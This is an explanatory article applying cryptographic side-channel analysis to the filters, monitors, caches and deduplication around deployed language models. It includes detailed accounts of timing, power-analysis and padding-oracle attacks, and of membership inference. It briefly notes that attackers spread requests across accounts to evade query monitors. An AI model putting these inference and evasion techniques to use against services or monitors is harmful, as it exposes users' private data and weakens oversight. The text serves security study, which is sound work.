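# Side-channel analysis from cryptography applied to the filters and monitors around language models

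## What a side channel is, and which components surround a language model

In computer security, a side channel is a way to learn a secret from how a system behaves rather than from its intended output or a flaw in its algorithm. Cryptographers have taken side channels seriously since 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer spends on decryption can reveal the secret key. A language model open to the public is surrounded by programs that clean its training data, screen its users' requests, store partial results and check its answers. These programs handle information that somebody wants to keep private, and researchers have begun to ask whether the programs' behaviour reveals it.

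Side channels don't need computers. In Washington, for example, late-night pizza deliveries to government buildings rose before the bombing of Iraq began on the evening of 16 January 1991. Frank Meeks, who owned 43 Domino's outlets in the area, told the Los Angeles Times (*Slice of Life*, 1991) that late-night deliveries to the Pentagon had climbed from three on 7 January to 101 on the night of the 15th. The White House received 55 pizzas between ten that night and two in the morning.

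A side channel needs a secret and an observable, which is something an outsider can measure, and the observable must depend on the secret. In the pizza example, the secret was that an attack was close, and the observable was pizza orders. The orders depended on the secret because a crisis keeps staff at their desks late, and people working at midnight order food.

A side channel may be only loosely tied to the activity it reveals. The CIA ordered a record 21 late-night pizzas the night before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but its orders dropped in the week before the bombing. Noise can weaken the link further. Fox 5 DC, in *What is the Pentagon Pizza Index?*, reported Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's joke that he had thought of ordering pizza on random nights to confuse the people who now track orders online. The Pentagon also disputes that the trackers' posts match events at all. Anyone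 acting on a side channel therefore needs to know how often it is wrong.

Official definitions of a side channel have widened over time. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an older entry, *Side-Channel Attack*, covers only leakage from a physical cryptosystem. A 2025 entry, *side channel*, covers any secret that someone can infer from a program's "non-functional characteristics", such as running time or memory use, or from physical effects such as power consumption. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) went further and applied the term to cases where the system's ordinary response, such as a refusal, reveals the information. A refusal is arguably functional output, but it closely resembles an error message, which cryptographers have long counted as a side channel.

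### One request through a deployed service

Suppose a user pastes in a letter from a landlord and asks for a reply. The service puts the operator's standing instructions before the user's text, and the combined text is the prompt. Services differ in which steps follow and in what order.

A query monitor checks requests for signs of misuse. Some monitors check each request alone. Others compare requests across accounts, because an attacker can spread a suspicious series of requests over several identities (a Sybil attack) so that no single account looks odd. To make that comparison, the monitor must keep some record of other users' requests.

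Next, a tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens (short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from the statistics of a large body of text, so a common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several.

The model has to process every token of the prompt before it can write anything. In the usual design, the result for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts open with the same words, the results for the opening are identical. A prefix cache stores these results and reuses them. This saves a lot of computation when thousands of users send prompts that begin with the same instructions.

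To generate the reply, the model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The service picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the model produces an end-of-reply marker or the reply reaches a length limit. A longer reply therefore takes more steps, and some services also vary the number of steps by guessing several tokens ahead.

An output filter checks the generated text. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared filters that check the user's input, the model's response, or both. In its two chat settings, checking only the response left users with the most useful answers, and checking both let fewer harmful answers through. Checking the response delays streaming (delivery of the answer as the model writes it) and comes too late to stop an action the model has already taken through a connected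 tool. When the filter flags a response, the service can block it, or have it rewritten once and block the new version if the same filter flags that too. Some output filters instead compare the text with the training data, to stop the model from reproducing that data word for word.

Last comes delivery, over an encrypted connection, often a few tokens at a time.

The components around a language model can change what a user sees while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They differ in their safeguards: Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while those on Mythos are looser because it is offered only to vetted customers. Anthropic also says that Fable's classifiers will block some harmless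 requests.

Other components ran long before the landlord's letter arrived, when the training data was being prepared. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, gathers text from public websites, and the company reports cleaning its data with several methods, including classification and deduplication. Deduplication removes identical or very similar items, partly to protect privacy. Debenedetti and colleagues note that a model is much more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data.

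| Component | When it runs | Private information it handles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection and filtering | Before training | Training records, including those it throws out |
| Deduplication | Before training | Training records, compared with one another |
| Query monitor | On each request | Other users' requests; the operator's rules for misuse |
| Tokeniser | On each request | The user's text; a vocabulary derived from earlier text |
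| Prefix cache | On each request | The openings of other users' prompts; standing instructions |
| Model | At each token | The prompt; whatever the model memorised in training |
| Output filter | During or after generation | The draft answer; block lists; sometimes the training text |
| Delivery | During or after generation | The answer in transit |

A bare model answers each request separately, so one user's request has no effect on another user's reply. Deduplication, cross-user monitoring and shared caching create dependencies between people's data. For example, whether deduplication keeps one person's record may depend on whether another person's record is present. Debenedetti and colleagues trace the extra leakage to these kinds of dependencies.

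### The observers

An ordinary user can send requests, read the answers and time them. Debenedetti and colleagues assume this user cannot access the model's weights but knows which components the service uses and how they work. The second assumption favours the attacker, but they defend it by arguing that most developers choose from a handful of standard implementations and that a secret configuration rarely stays secret for long.

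Someone watching the network can't read the words in encrypted traffic but can see the size and timing of the packets. Another observer, running a program on the same hardware as the model, may detect traces of the model's computation in shared memory or in the machine's power use.

The remaining observer contributes training data. NIST (2025) considers poisoning, the planting of doctored training data, difficult in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. It has still happened, mostly to systems that kept learning from new input. For example, attackers once sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Poisoning is easier when a developer crawls the public web, since anyone with a website might get a page into the training set, though the page would still have to get past the filters.

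### Membership inference and its error rates

Much of the research on leakage from models is about membership inference, which means determining whether a particular item was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if all the records come from patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Membership inference also applies to a log or a cache, where it means determining whether somebody has already sent a particular request.

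*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the observer a record from that dataset or a new one from the same source. The observer may query the model and must guess whether the record was in the dataset.

Two rates describe how well the observer does over many rounds. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the observer calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the observer calls members. The advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 if the observer is guessing and 1 if the observer is always right.

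An attack's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses with 50% accuracy for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy and an advantage of 0.001, although the first is disastrous for the users it identifies and the second is useless.

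The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record was in a model's training data when the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier, this attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it was most confident were in the training data. For this reason, the standard advice is now to report an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

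Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high when members are rare. If 1,000 of 10,000 candidates are members, an attack with a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% correctly names 10 members and wrongly names 9 others, so just over half of its accusations are correct. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, count an attack as reliable only if at least 95% of its accusations are correct when one in ten candidates is a member. They also require that the attack work on a competitive model that has not overfitted, with reasonable resources. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, but their review covers attacks on classifiers, so it doesn't settle the matter for language models.

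*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for membership inference against language models. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models to calibrate one of the strongest known attacks, then ran it on language models of 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random example that was not in the training set. Guessing scores 0.5. With one pass over a training set of the recommended size, the attack never scored above 0.7, and it scored 0.553 on the largest model. The attack worked better when training data was repeated, and its score on a 44-million-parameter model rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained the model twice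 on half the data instead of once on all of it.

After ordinary training, a model by itself seems to leak training-set membership only weakly on average. Debenedetti and colleagues count a component around the model as a privacy side channel only if it leaks significantly more than the model alone would to a similarly capable attacker.

### Sensitivity and differential privacy

A developer can measure how well known attacks work by counting errors. A guarantee against attacks nobody has invented yet has to be based on the computation itself and on how much one record can affect it.

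A component's sensitivity is the largest change in its output that can result from changing one record. A program that counts records has a sensitivity of 1, because adding a record raises the count by one. If one record can determine what happens to a hundred others, the sensitivity is far higher.

Random noise can hide a change of known size, and differential privacy makes this exact. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M a computation with some randomness in it, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such choice,

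Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Adding one person's record can raise the probability of any result an observer looks for to at most e^ε times what it would be otherwise, plus a small allowance δ. Because D and D′ can swap places, the same limit holds for removing a record. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record makes no difference. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1.

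This inequality limits membership inference. Let S be the set of results that lead an observer to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so the true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an observer who accepts a 0.1% false-positive rate can identify at most 0.27% of members, whatever attack they use.

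To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how much any one record can change the model at each step, which bounds the sensitivity, and add noise in proportion to that limit. The noise reduces accuracy, so people often accept a large ε. NIST gives the 2020 US census release as an example, with ε = 19.61. At that value, the factor e^ε is about 330 million, which guarantees almost nothing. The actual protection may be much stronger, because the analysis assumes the worst case and is often loose, but the evidence for that has to come from tests rather than the proof.

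The proof still holds whatever anyone later does to the output, which NIST lists among the reasons for the method's popularity. It does not automatically cover a step that runs on the data before the private computation, since that step can turn a change in one record into a change in many.

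## 1995 to 1999: secret keys recovered from time and power measurements

Until the mid-1990s, cryptographers mostly treated a cipher as a mathematical function that turns a message and a key into scrambled text. They judged it by how hard it would be to find the key from the messages and the scrambled text alone. In *Investigations of Power Analysis Attacks on Smartcards*, Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan (1999) point out that this analysis cannot find weaknesses that arise when somebody builds the cipher into a particular machine.

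Designers assumed that the machine would reveal nothing except its output. In *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher* (Yost, 2023), Kocher, who overturned this assumption, said that many designers still picture a "completely sealed black box". This is risky because a cipher scrambles a message in many steps, and someone who learns even a little about the values between the steps can usually work out the key.

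Researchers already knew that running times could leak information. *Timing Channel Threatens RSA Security* (1995), an item in the computer-security newsletter Cipher, noted that most vendors and many specialists had dismissed such leaks as insignificant. They had some reason to, because earlier timing attacks either recovered only part of the key or required the time of each separate step, according to Kaliski's *Timing Attacks on Cryptosystems* (1996), a bulletin from the research arm of the company RSA Data Security. The total time seemed to reveal little more than how many of the key's binary digits (bits) were 1s. For DES, then the US encryption standard, that count gives about 4 bits of information about the 56-bit key.

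### The announcement

Kocher was 22 in 1995 and had just finished a biology degree at Stanford. He had read about the best mathematical attacks on ciphers, but they needed far more messages and computing power than he had. He wrote fast low-level code, so he knew that some operations take longer on some inputs than on others. These timing differences gave him much stronger statistical clues than the mathematical attacks did, so he needed only dozens to thousands of operations instead of billions.

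On the evening of 10 December 1995, Kocher told the Cypherpunks mailing list that he had released the details of an attack on RSA and other widely used systems (*Announce*, 1995). The next morning the story was on the front page of the New York Times. Markoff compared the attack to a burglar using a stopwatch to time people as they enter the code on a push-button lock (*Secure Digital Transactions Just Got a Little Less Secure*, 1995).

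Experts disagreed about how much the attack mattered. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, told Markoff that it was interesting but "not easy to mount". James Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security, called the danger more theoretical than real. Martin Hellman, co-inventor of public-key encryption, thought that the attack would pose no threat in perhaps 99% of cases, but that ignoring the rest would give the whole field a bad name. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, paid Kocher a $1,000 bounty and changed its software.

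### Square-and-multiply

The full account is Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. The target is a calculation that RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two public-key systems, both perform with a secret key:

R = y^x mod n

Here x is the secret key, n is a public number, and y is a number the attacker can see, such as an incoming message. "Mod n" means the remainder after division by n.

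A real key is hundreds of bits long, so multiplying y by itself x times would take far too long. Square-and-multiply avoids this by working through the bits of x from left to right, starting with a running result of 1. For each bit, the computer multiplies the running result by y if the bit is 1 and skips the multiplication if it is 0. In both cases, it then squares the result before moving to the next bit.

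Suppose the key is 13, which is 1101 in binary, with y = 5 and n = 23.

| Key bit | Multiply by 5? | Result, mod 23 | Squared for the next bit, mod 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 × 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 × 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 0 | Skip | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 18 × 5 | 21 | Not needed |

So 5^13 mod 23 is 21, and the computer needed three multiplications and three squarings to find it.

A key with more 1s takes longer to process, whatever the message, but this reveals only how many 1s it has. Kocher instead used differences in timing between messages. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved, which depend on the message and the key bits processed so far. Some messages therefore cause a slow multiplication at the second bit and others at the third, in a pattern that depends on the key.

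An attacker who knows the message and the first few bits of the key can repeat the calculation up to that point. In the example, an attacker who knows that the first bit is 1 can work out that the running result is now 2. If the second bit is 1, the computer next multiplies 2 by 5 and squares the result, 10. If the second bit is 0, it just squares 2. The attacker can predict how long each should take.

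Kocher first imagined an extreme case in which a few multiplications take longer than an entire normal calculation. The attacker picks out the messages for which the multiplication at the next key bit would be one of the slow ones. If the computer ever answers such a message quickly, it skipped the multiplication, so the bit is 0. If the computer is slow every time, the bit is probably 1.

Doing the multiplication every time and throwing away the result when the bit is 0 doesn't help, because the number that the computer squares next still depends on the bit, and so does everything after it.

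### Testing a guess by its variance

On real machines the differences are much smaller. Kocher timed RSAREF, a free encryption toolkit, on a 120 MHz Pentium. One multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 12. A whole calculation took about 420,000 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 235. Kocher needed statistics because the variation from a single multiplication was too small to pick out from the total.

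He wrote the total time for one message as

T = e + t₀ + t₁ + … + t₍w−1₎

where w is the number of bits in the key, tᵢ is the time spent on bit i, and e covers measurement error and other overhead. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. When quantities are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Across many messages, then, the variance of T is Var(e) + w Var(t).

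The attacker guesses the first b bits, calculates how long those steps should have taken for each message, and subtracts that from the measured total. If the guess is right, b sources of variation disappear, and the remaining variance is

Var(e) + (w − b) Var(t)

Now suppose that only the first c of the b guessed bits are right. From the first mistake onwards, the attacker is working with the wrong numbers and predicting the times of multiplications that never happened. Subtracting these unrelated times adds variation. The real times of w − c steps are still in the total, and the attacker has added b − c imaginary ones, so the variance is

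Var(e) + (w + b − 2c) Var(t)

The published paper has w − b + 2c in this formula, which is a sign error. In the paper's next sentence, Kocher explains that each correct step lowers the variance by Var(t) and each step after a mistake raises it by the same amount, which gives the version above.

For example, if a key has 16 bits, each step has a variance of 1, and the measurement error has a variance of 20, the total variance starts at 36. The table compares an attacker who guesses every bit correctly with one who gets the fifth bit wrong and continues.

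| Bits guessed | Variance if all are right | Variance if the fifth is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 31 | 33 |
| 8 | 28 | 36 |
| 12 | 24 | 40 |
| 16 | 20 | 44 |

At the fifth bit the gap is only 2, and with few timings the attacker could easily choose the wrong value. But the gap widens by 2 with every further bit. After a mistake, the variance rises when it should fall, so the attacker can notice and go back. Kocher suggested keeping a list of the most likely partial keys and always extending the best one, which greatly reduces the number of timings needed.

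He also estimated how often the right guess would have the lower variance. With j timings and negligible measurement error, the probability is

Φ(√(j(b − c) / (2(w − b))))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To allow for measurement error, one can repeat his derivation with e left in, which replaces w − b with w − b + Var(e)/Var(t). For the first bit of the 16-bit example, 250 timings then give the right answer about 97% of the time.

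RSAREF processes a key two bits at a time. For a 256-bit key, Kocher's formula predicted that 250 timings would identify a correct first step 84% of the time. In his experiment, the correct guess won 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88.5%. The formula applies to the hardest part of the key, because the unexplained variation in the timings shrinks as the attacker learns more bits. But Kocher's timings were very accurate, and an attacker with noisier ones would need more.

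In 1998 Dhem, Quisquater and colleagues carried out a timing attack on a real product, an early version of the CASCADE smart card. They recovered a 512-bit key from 300,000 timings in a few hours, and a 128-bit key from fewer than 10,000 timings in a few seconds on a personal computer.

Steps other than square-and-multiply can also leak timing information. Many RSA programs save time by first dividing the message by a secret prime number p and keeping the remainder. If the message is already smaller than p, there is nothing to subtract, so this step is faster. In RSAREF it took 42.1 microseconds on average for numbers below p and 73.9 for numbers above it. The time therefore shows whether a number is above or below p, and Kocher pointed out that an attacker could combine many such comparisons to narrow down the value of p.

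### Reading a power trace

After the timing paper, companies hired Kocher to evaluate smart cards, plastic cards with a small computer inside. He didn't have the equipment to take the chips apart, so he bought the cheapest oscilloscope in a local electronics shop. With it, he could see that a card's power use revealed information about its computation.

Smart cards are easy to measure because they have no battery and draw their power from the card reader, as Koeune and Standaert explain in *A Tutorial on Physical Security and Side-Channel Attacks*. An attacker can put a small resistor in the circuit and record the voltage across it. The resulting series of readings, called a trace, can contain thousands of numbers for each operation, whereas a timing measurement gives only one. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun noted in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999) that suitable recording equipment cost less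 than $400.

In simple power analysis, the attacker reads the secret directly from a trace of the device's power consumption. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) shows an RSA trace in which multiplications appear as taller peaks than squarings. A multiplication between two squarings means that the key bit was 1, and two squarings in a row mean that it was 0.

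Programmers can prevent most of this by writing code that performs the same operations whatever the key is. Kocher wrote in *Differential Power Analysis* (1998), his first public description of power analysis, that building devices that resist the simple version was not particularly hard.

Differential power analysis works even when the sequence of operations never changes. A chip's power use depends slightly on the data it handles, so processing a 1 may draw a little more or less current than processing a 0. The difference is usually too small to see in one trace, but it shows up in the average of many.

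The 2011 paper demonstrates this on AES, the standard that replaced DES. The demonstration uses the version of AES with a 16-byte key, where each byte has 256 possible values. At the start of an encryption, the card combines each byte of the message with one byte of the key and looks up the result in a public table. Each output from the table depends on one byte of the message, which the attacker knows, and one byte of the key.

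Kocher and his co-authors recorded 4,000 encryptions of random messages under the same key. At the first table lookup, the power readings averaged 120 units, with a standard deviation of about 11. They sorted the traces by the last bit of the value from the table, which they could calculate because they knew the key. The average was 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. The two groups overlap so much that a single reading is almost useless for guessing the bit. But with about 2,000 traces in each group, the difference of 5 units is roughly 15 times what chance would typically produce.

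An attacker who doesn't know the key byte can try all 256 values. For each value, the attacker calculates what the bit would have been in every trace, sorts the traces into two groups by that bit, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. When the value is right, the groups differ in that bit, and the difference between their averages stays near 5 however many traces there are. A wrong value sorts the traces almost at random, so each group contains a mixture of 1s and 0s and the difference shrinks towards zero as the number of traces grows. In the demonstration, the correct byte was 103, and its spikes were far larger than those of the neighbouring values.

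The attacker calculates the difference at every point of the trace and looks for a spike, so they don't need to know when the lookup happens. They can use the same traces for all 16 key bytes, testing 16 × 256 = 4,096 values in total. Trying whole keys would take up to 2^128 guesses, a 39-digit number.

The 1999 paper demonstrated the attack on DES, where each table lookup depends on six bits of the key. Testing 64 guesses for each of the eight tables gives 48 of the 56 key bits, and the attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 combinations. In one measurement, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the normal variation at that point, but the attack still worked with 1,000 traces.

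Some wrong guesses also produce large spikes. In one of the DES tables, a guess with only its first bit wrong gives the wrong value for a certain output bit in 60 of 64 cases, so its spike is almost as large as the correct guess's, but upside down. An attacker who knows the table can calculate this pattern in advance and use it to confirm the correct guess.

In June 1998 Kocher announced that his company had tested a large number of smart cards and found every one vulnerable. He published a description of the attack then because an Australian newspaper had reported on it. Fixing the problem meant changing hardware, and he hadn't known whom to warn, since so many card makers, chip makers and payment companies were involved that the news was bound to leak. By 1999 his team had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

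### Why noise delays the attack

The obvious defence is to make the measurements noisier. Markoff's article mentioned adding random steps to hide how long decryption takes. This helps, but attackers can compensate by taking more measurements.

Suppose a bit changes a measurement by d, and random noise has a standard deviation of σ. Averaging m measurements reduces the noise's standard deviation to σ/√m but leaves the bit's effect at d. To see the effect, the attacker needs σ/√m to be well below d, so m must grow in proportion to (σ/d)². Doubling the noise or halving the bit's effect therefore quadruples the number of measurements needed.

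The 2011 paper compares this to detecting a biased coin. Each toss gives only heads or tails, but with enough tosses anyone can measure the bias to any precision. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, 100 tosses will rarely reveal it, but after 10,000 tosses the extra heads amount to about two standard deviations.

The same rule applies to the 16-bit key. If the standard deviation of the measurement error is ten times larger, the variance of the error rises from 20 to 2,000. The attacker then needs about 14,400 timings, up from 250, to guess the first bit with 97% confidence.

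Kocher worked through a larger case in 1996. Suppose an attacker can break a system with 1,000 timings when its running time has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. If the owner adds random delays with a standard deviation of one second, 100 times larger, the attacker needs 100² times as many timings, or 10 million. Delays that vary this much would have to average several seconds per operation.

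Kocher acknowledged that most attackers could not collect ten million timings, but he added that cryptographers don't usually accept so small a safety factor. Even DES, whose key was already too short by then, has about 72,000 trillion possible keys.

Messerges and his colleagues tested how averaging affects power measurements. On a smart card, they measured a noise level of 7.5 millivolts and a signal of 6.5 millivolts from a single bit. Allowing for the other bits the card was handling, they predicted that averaging 1,000 traces would make the signal 7.5 times the noise. In their experiments, it was 7 to 10 times the noise. According to their formula, this ratio grows with the square root of the number of traces, so 4,000 traces would double it.

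Averaging removes only noise that is unrelated to the secret, and it works best when the signal appears at the same point in every trace. Some manufacturers therefore made their devices run operations in a random order or pause at random moments. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun warned that attackers can often undo this by processing the traces first, for example by realigning them. They had seen several vulnerable products pass security reviews because the reviewers had used only naive methods.

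### The conditions behind the attacks

In all the statistical attacks, the attacker has to predict what the machine does. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key (Kerckhoffs's principle). This is realistic for RSA, DES and AES, since the methods are public and a device carries out the same steps for every message. Timing attacks require fairly detailed knowledge, because the attacker must estimate how long each multiplication takes. For differential power analysis, the attacker only needs to know which cipher the device runs, not how the programmer wrote it, because the spikes show where the relevant work happens.

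The key also has to stay the same, because thousands of measurements are useful only if they all depend on one secret. Kocher said his timing attack fails if the system picks a new exponent each time. Kaliski reported that two of RSA Data Security's toolkits were vulnerable when they ran RSA but not Diffie-Hellman. Both use the same kind of calculation, but the toolkits chose a new exponent for every Diffie-Hellman call.

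The attacker must also be able to guess a small part of the key and check it without knowing the rest, which Koeune and Standaert call divide and conquer. In the timing attack, the attacker recovers the parts in order, so a wrong guess makes the later ones unreliable until the attacker goes back and corrects it, while in the AES attack each byte can be guessed independently. Good ciphers allow divide and conquer only briefly. By the end of the first of its ten rounds, AES has mixed each byte with so many others that the spikes disappear. An attacker who could measure only the middle rounds would have to guess much more of the key at once.

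Finally, the attacker needs many measurements, usually with a different known input each time. Blinding, the main early defence against timing attacks, hides the input. The device first multiplies each message by a secret random number, so the attacker can no longer predict the steps. Collecting the measurements can be quick. In the 2011 paper, a programmable chip encrypted 65,536 blocks of data in a single recording, and the whole attack took 125 seconds from the first measurement to the complete key. An attacker can also collect plenty of data from a stolen smart card or a web server that answers every request. By contrast, Kaliski considered encrypting files in private and signing documents offline to be safe from timing attacks, because no outsider can time the work.

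## 1998 to 2013: leakage from error messages, compression and shared storage

Kocher's attacks relied on measuring time or electric current. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Laboratories showed that an attacker could decrypt a message without measuring either, if the server that received it reported whether the contents were correctly formatted.

Measured leakage comes from a quantity that varies with the secret, such as running time, power use or message length, while decision leakage comes from a choice that an outsider can see a component make, such as accepting or rejecting a message. Measurements are usually noisy, so an attacker may need thousands of them, but a single decision can sometimes settle a question for certain. Debenedetti and colleagues draw much the same distinction in machine learning, and compare their attacks to those on error messages and on deduplication in cloud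 storage. When training data is deduplicated or a detector rejects repeated queries, an outsider may also be able to observe the decision.

### Error messages

PKCS #1 is a standard for arranging a message before encrypting it with RSA. In the version that Bleichenbacher attacked, the block had to begin with the bytes 0 and 2. SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic and later became TLS, used this format when a browser sent a server the secret from which both would derive their session keys. The server decrypted the block and checked its format, and some servers returned an error if the format was wrong. An eavesdropper could record the encrypted block from somebody else's session and send altered copies to the same server.

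RSA encrypts a number m as m^e mod n, where e and n are public. Without knowing m, an attacker can choose a number s and multiply the ciphertext by s^e, which turns it into the encryption of s × m mod n. The server's reply then reveals whether s × m mod n falls in the range of correctly formatted numbers. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that this one bit per reply is enough to recover m.

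To see how single bits add up, suppose that n is 1,000, that the server accepts any number below 500, and that m, a whole number from 0 to 999, is 693. The attacker doubles the multiplier each time.

| Multiplier | Number the server checks | Reply | Values of m still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 693 | Reject | 500–999 |
| 2 | 386 | Accept | 500–749 |
| 4 | 772 | Reject | 625–749 |
| 8 | 544 | Reject | 688–749 |
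| 16 | 88 | Accept | 688–718 |
| 32 | 176 | Accept | 688–703 |
| 64 | 352 | Accept | 688–695 |
| 128 | 704 | Reject | 692–695 |
| 256 | 408 | Accept | 692–693 |
| 512 | 816 | Reject | 693 |

After the first reply, the attacker knows that m is at least 500, so 2m is at least 1,000. The server then accepts 2m, so the remainder of 2m is below 500. This means 2m is below 1,500, and m is below 750. Each later reply halves the range again. Ten replies are enough for 1,000 possibilities because 2^10 is 1,024, and twenty would be enough for a million.

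At that rate, a 1,024-bit number would take about 1,024 replies. Bleichenbacher's attack needed roughly a million because the real format check reveals much less per reply than the check in the example. Fewer than one random block in 30,000 begins with the right two bytes, so at first almost every reply is a rejection that rules out very little. The attack decrypts one message and does not recover the server's private key, but in SSL that message was enough to read the recorded session.

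*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes a more efficient attack of this kind on a different type of encryption. A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of a fixed size, such as 8 bytes, so the sender has to fill up the last block with padding. Under one common rule, the padding is one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiver checks that the padding follows the rule.

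In cipher block chaining (CBC) mode, the receiver decrypts each block and then combines the result with the previous encrypted block by XOR, which flips each bit of the result where the previous encrypted block has a 1. An attacker who flips a bit in the previous encrypted block therefore flips the bit at the same position in the receiver's final text, and so can make precise changes to text they cannot read.

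Suppose the last byte of the text is 83. The attacker sends the receiver a version with each of the 256 possible changes to that byte. XORing 83 with 82 gives 1, which is valid padding, so the receiver reports no padding error for that version. The attacker then knows that the change was 82 and the result was 1, and XORing them gives the original 83. (Another change may also produce valid padding by accident, but one more query can rule this out.) The attacker then sets the last byte to 2 and searches for a change that makes the byte before it 2 as well.

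Recovering an 8-byte block one byte at a time takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts, apart from the occasional extra check, while guessing all 8 bytes at once could take 2^64, or about 18 quintillion. The padding check again allows divide and conquer because its result can depend on a single byte.

The attack was harder against TLS because each message also carried a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key so that the receiver can detect tampering. An altered message nearly always fails the MAC check even if its padding is valid, so the attacker has to find out which of the two checks it failed. OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004) called it a bad idea for TLS 1.0 to have separate error codes for the two failures. The codes were encrypted in transit, so an eavesdropper couldn't read them, but an attacker might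 find them in a server's error log.

ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) explains that the sender should encrypt the message first and then compute the MAC, so that the receiver can discard a forgery before decrypting it. In CBC mode, TLS computed the MAC first and then encrypted, so the receiver had to decrypt the attacker's text and examine its padding before it could detect the tampering.

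### Timing over a network

Sending the same error for both failures hides the decision, but an attacker may still be able to tell the failures apart by timing them. This works only if the time difference can still be measured over a network.

Until 2003 most timing attacks had been on weak devices such as smart cards. In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, Brumley and Boneh (2003) extracted the private RSA key of a web server on another machine in their local network. The server used OpenSSL, a free encryption toolkit. Like the leak Kocher had noticed in RSAREF, the one they used depended on whether a number was above or below a secret prime. They searched for the prime much as in the table above, except that they had to infer each answer from many timings.

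Crosby, Riedi and Wallach, in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, designed filters to remove most of the random variation in network delays. With these filters, an attacker could time events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and to within 100 nanoseconds on a local network. The timing difference that Kocher found in RSAREF was about 32 microseconds, but it would be smaller on a faster computer and harder to detect from a distance.

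Versions 1.1 and 1.2 of TLS were meant to remove the timing difference between the two failures. According to Packt's textbook chapter *Lucky 13*, a receiver that found malformed padding still had to check the MAC so that it would not reply early. But malformed padding doesn't show where the message ends. Under the standards, the receiver was supposed to treat the message as if it had no padding and compute the MAC over slightly more text. The hash functions in these MACs process text in 64-byte pieces, so a few extra bytes sometimes require another piece and slightly more time.

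AlFardan and Paterson, of Royal Holloway, University of London, exploited this difference in 2013. They called the attack Lucky Thirteen because the MAC also covers 13 bytes of header information, which happen to make the attack more efficient. They demonstrated it against OpenSSL and GnuTLS, and helped developers prepare patches before announcing it. The attack revealed the same secret as Vaudenay's, through the same decision. The designers had stopped exposing that decision directly, but attackers could still infer it from measurements.

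*Attack of the week* (2013), a cryptography blog post, explained that the attack could recover passwords and login cookies in the right circumstances. It described the attack as borderline practical against DTLS, a variant of TLS for traffic that can tolerate lost packets, and more theoretical against ordinary TLS. One reason is that TLS closes the connection after a failed check, so each attempt needs a new connection with the same secret in the same place.

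### Compression

Encryption usually hides the contents of a message but not its length. If the sender compresses the message first, the encrypted length can reveal information about the contents, because how much a message shrinks depends on what it contains.

Some cryptographers had considered compression a benefit. In May 2001 a contributor to a mailing list argued for leaving it on unless there was a good reason to turn it off (*The role of compression in cryptosystems*). An attacker who tries every key recognises the right one by patterns in the decrypted text, and well-compressed text has few recognisable patterns. The contributor thought compression would even protect a block of DES-encrypted text from a machine that civil-liberties campaigners had built to try every key.

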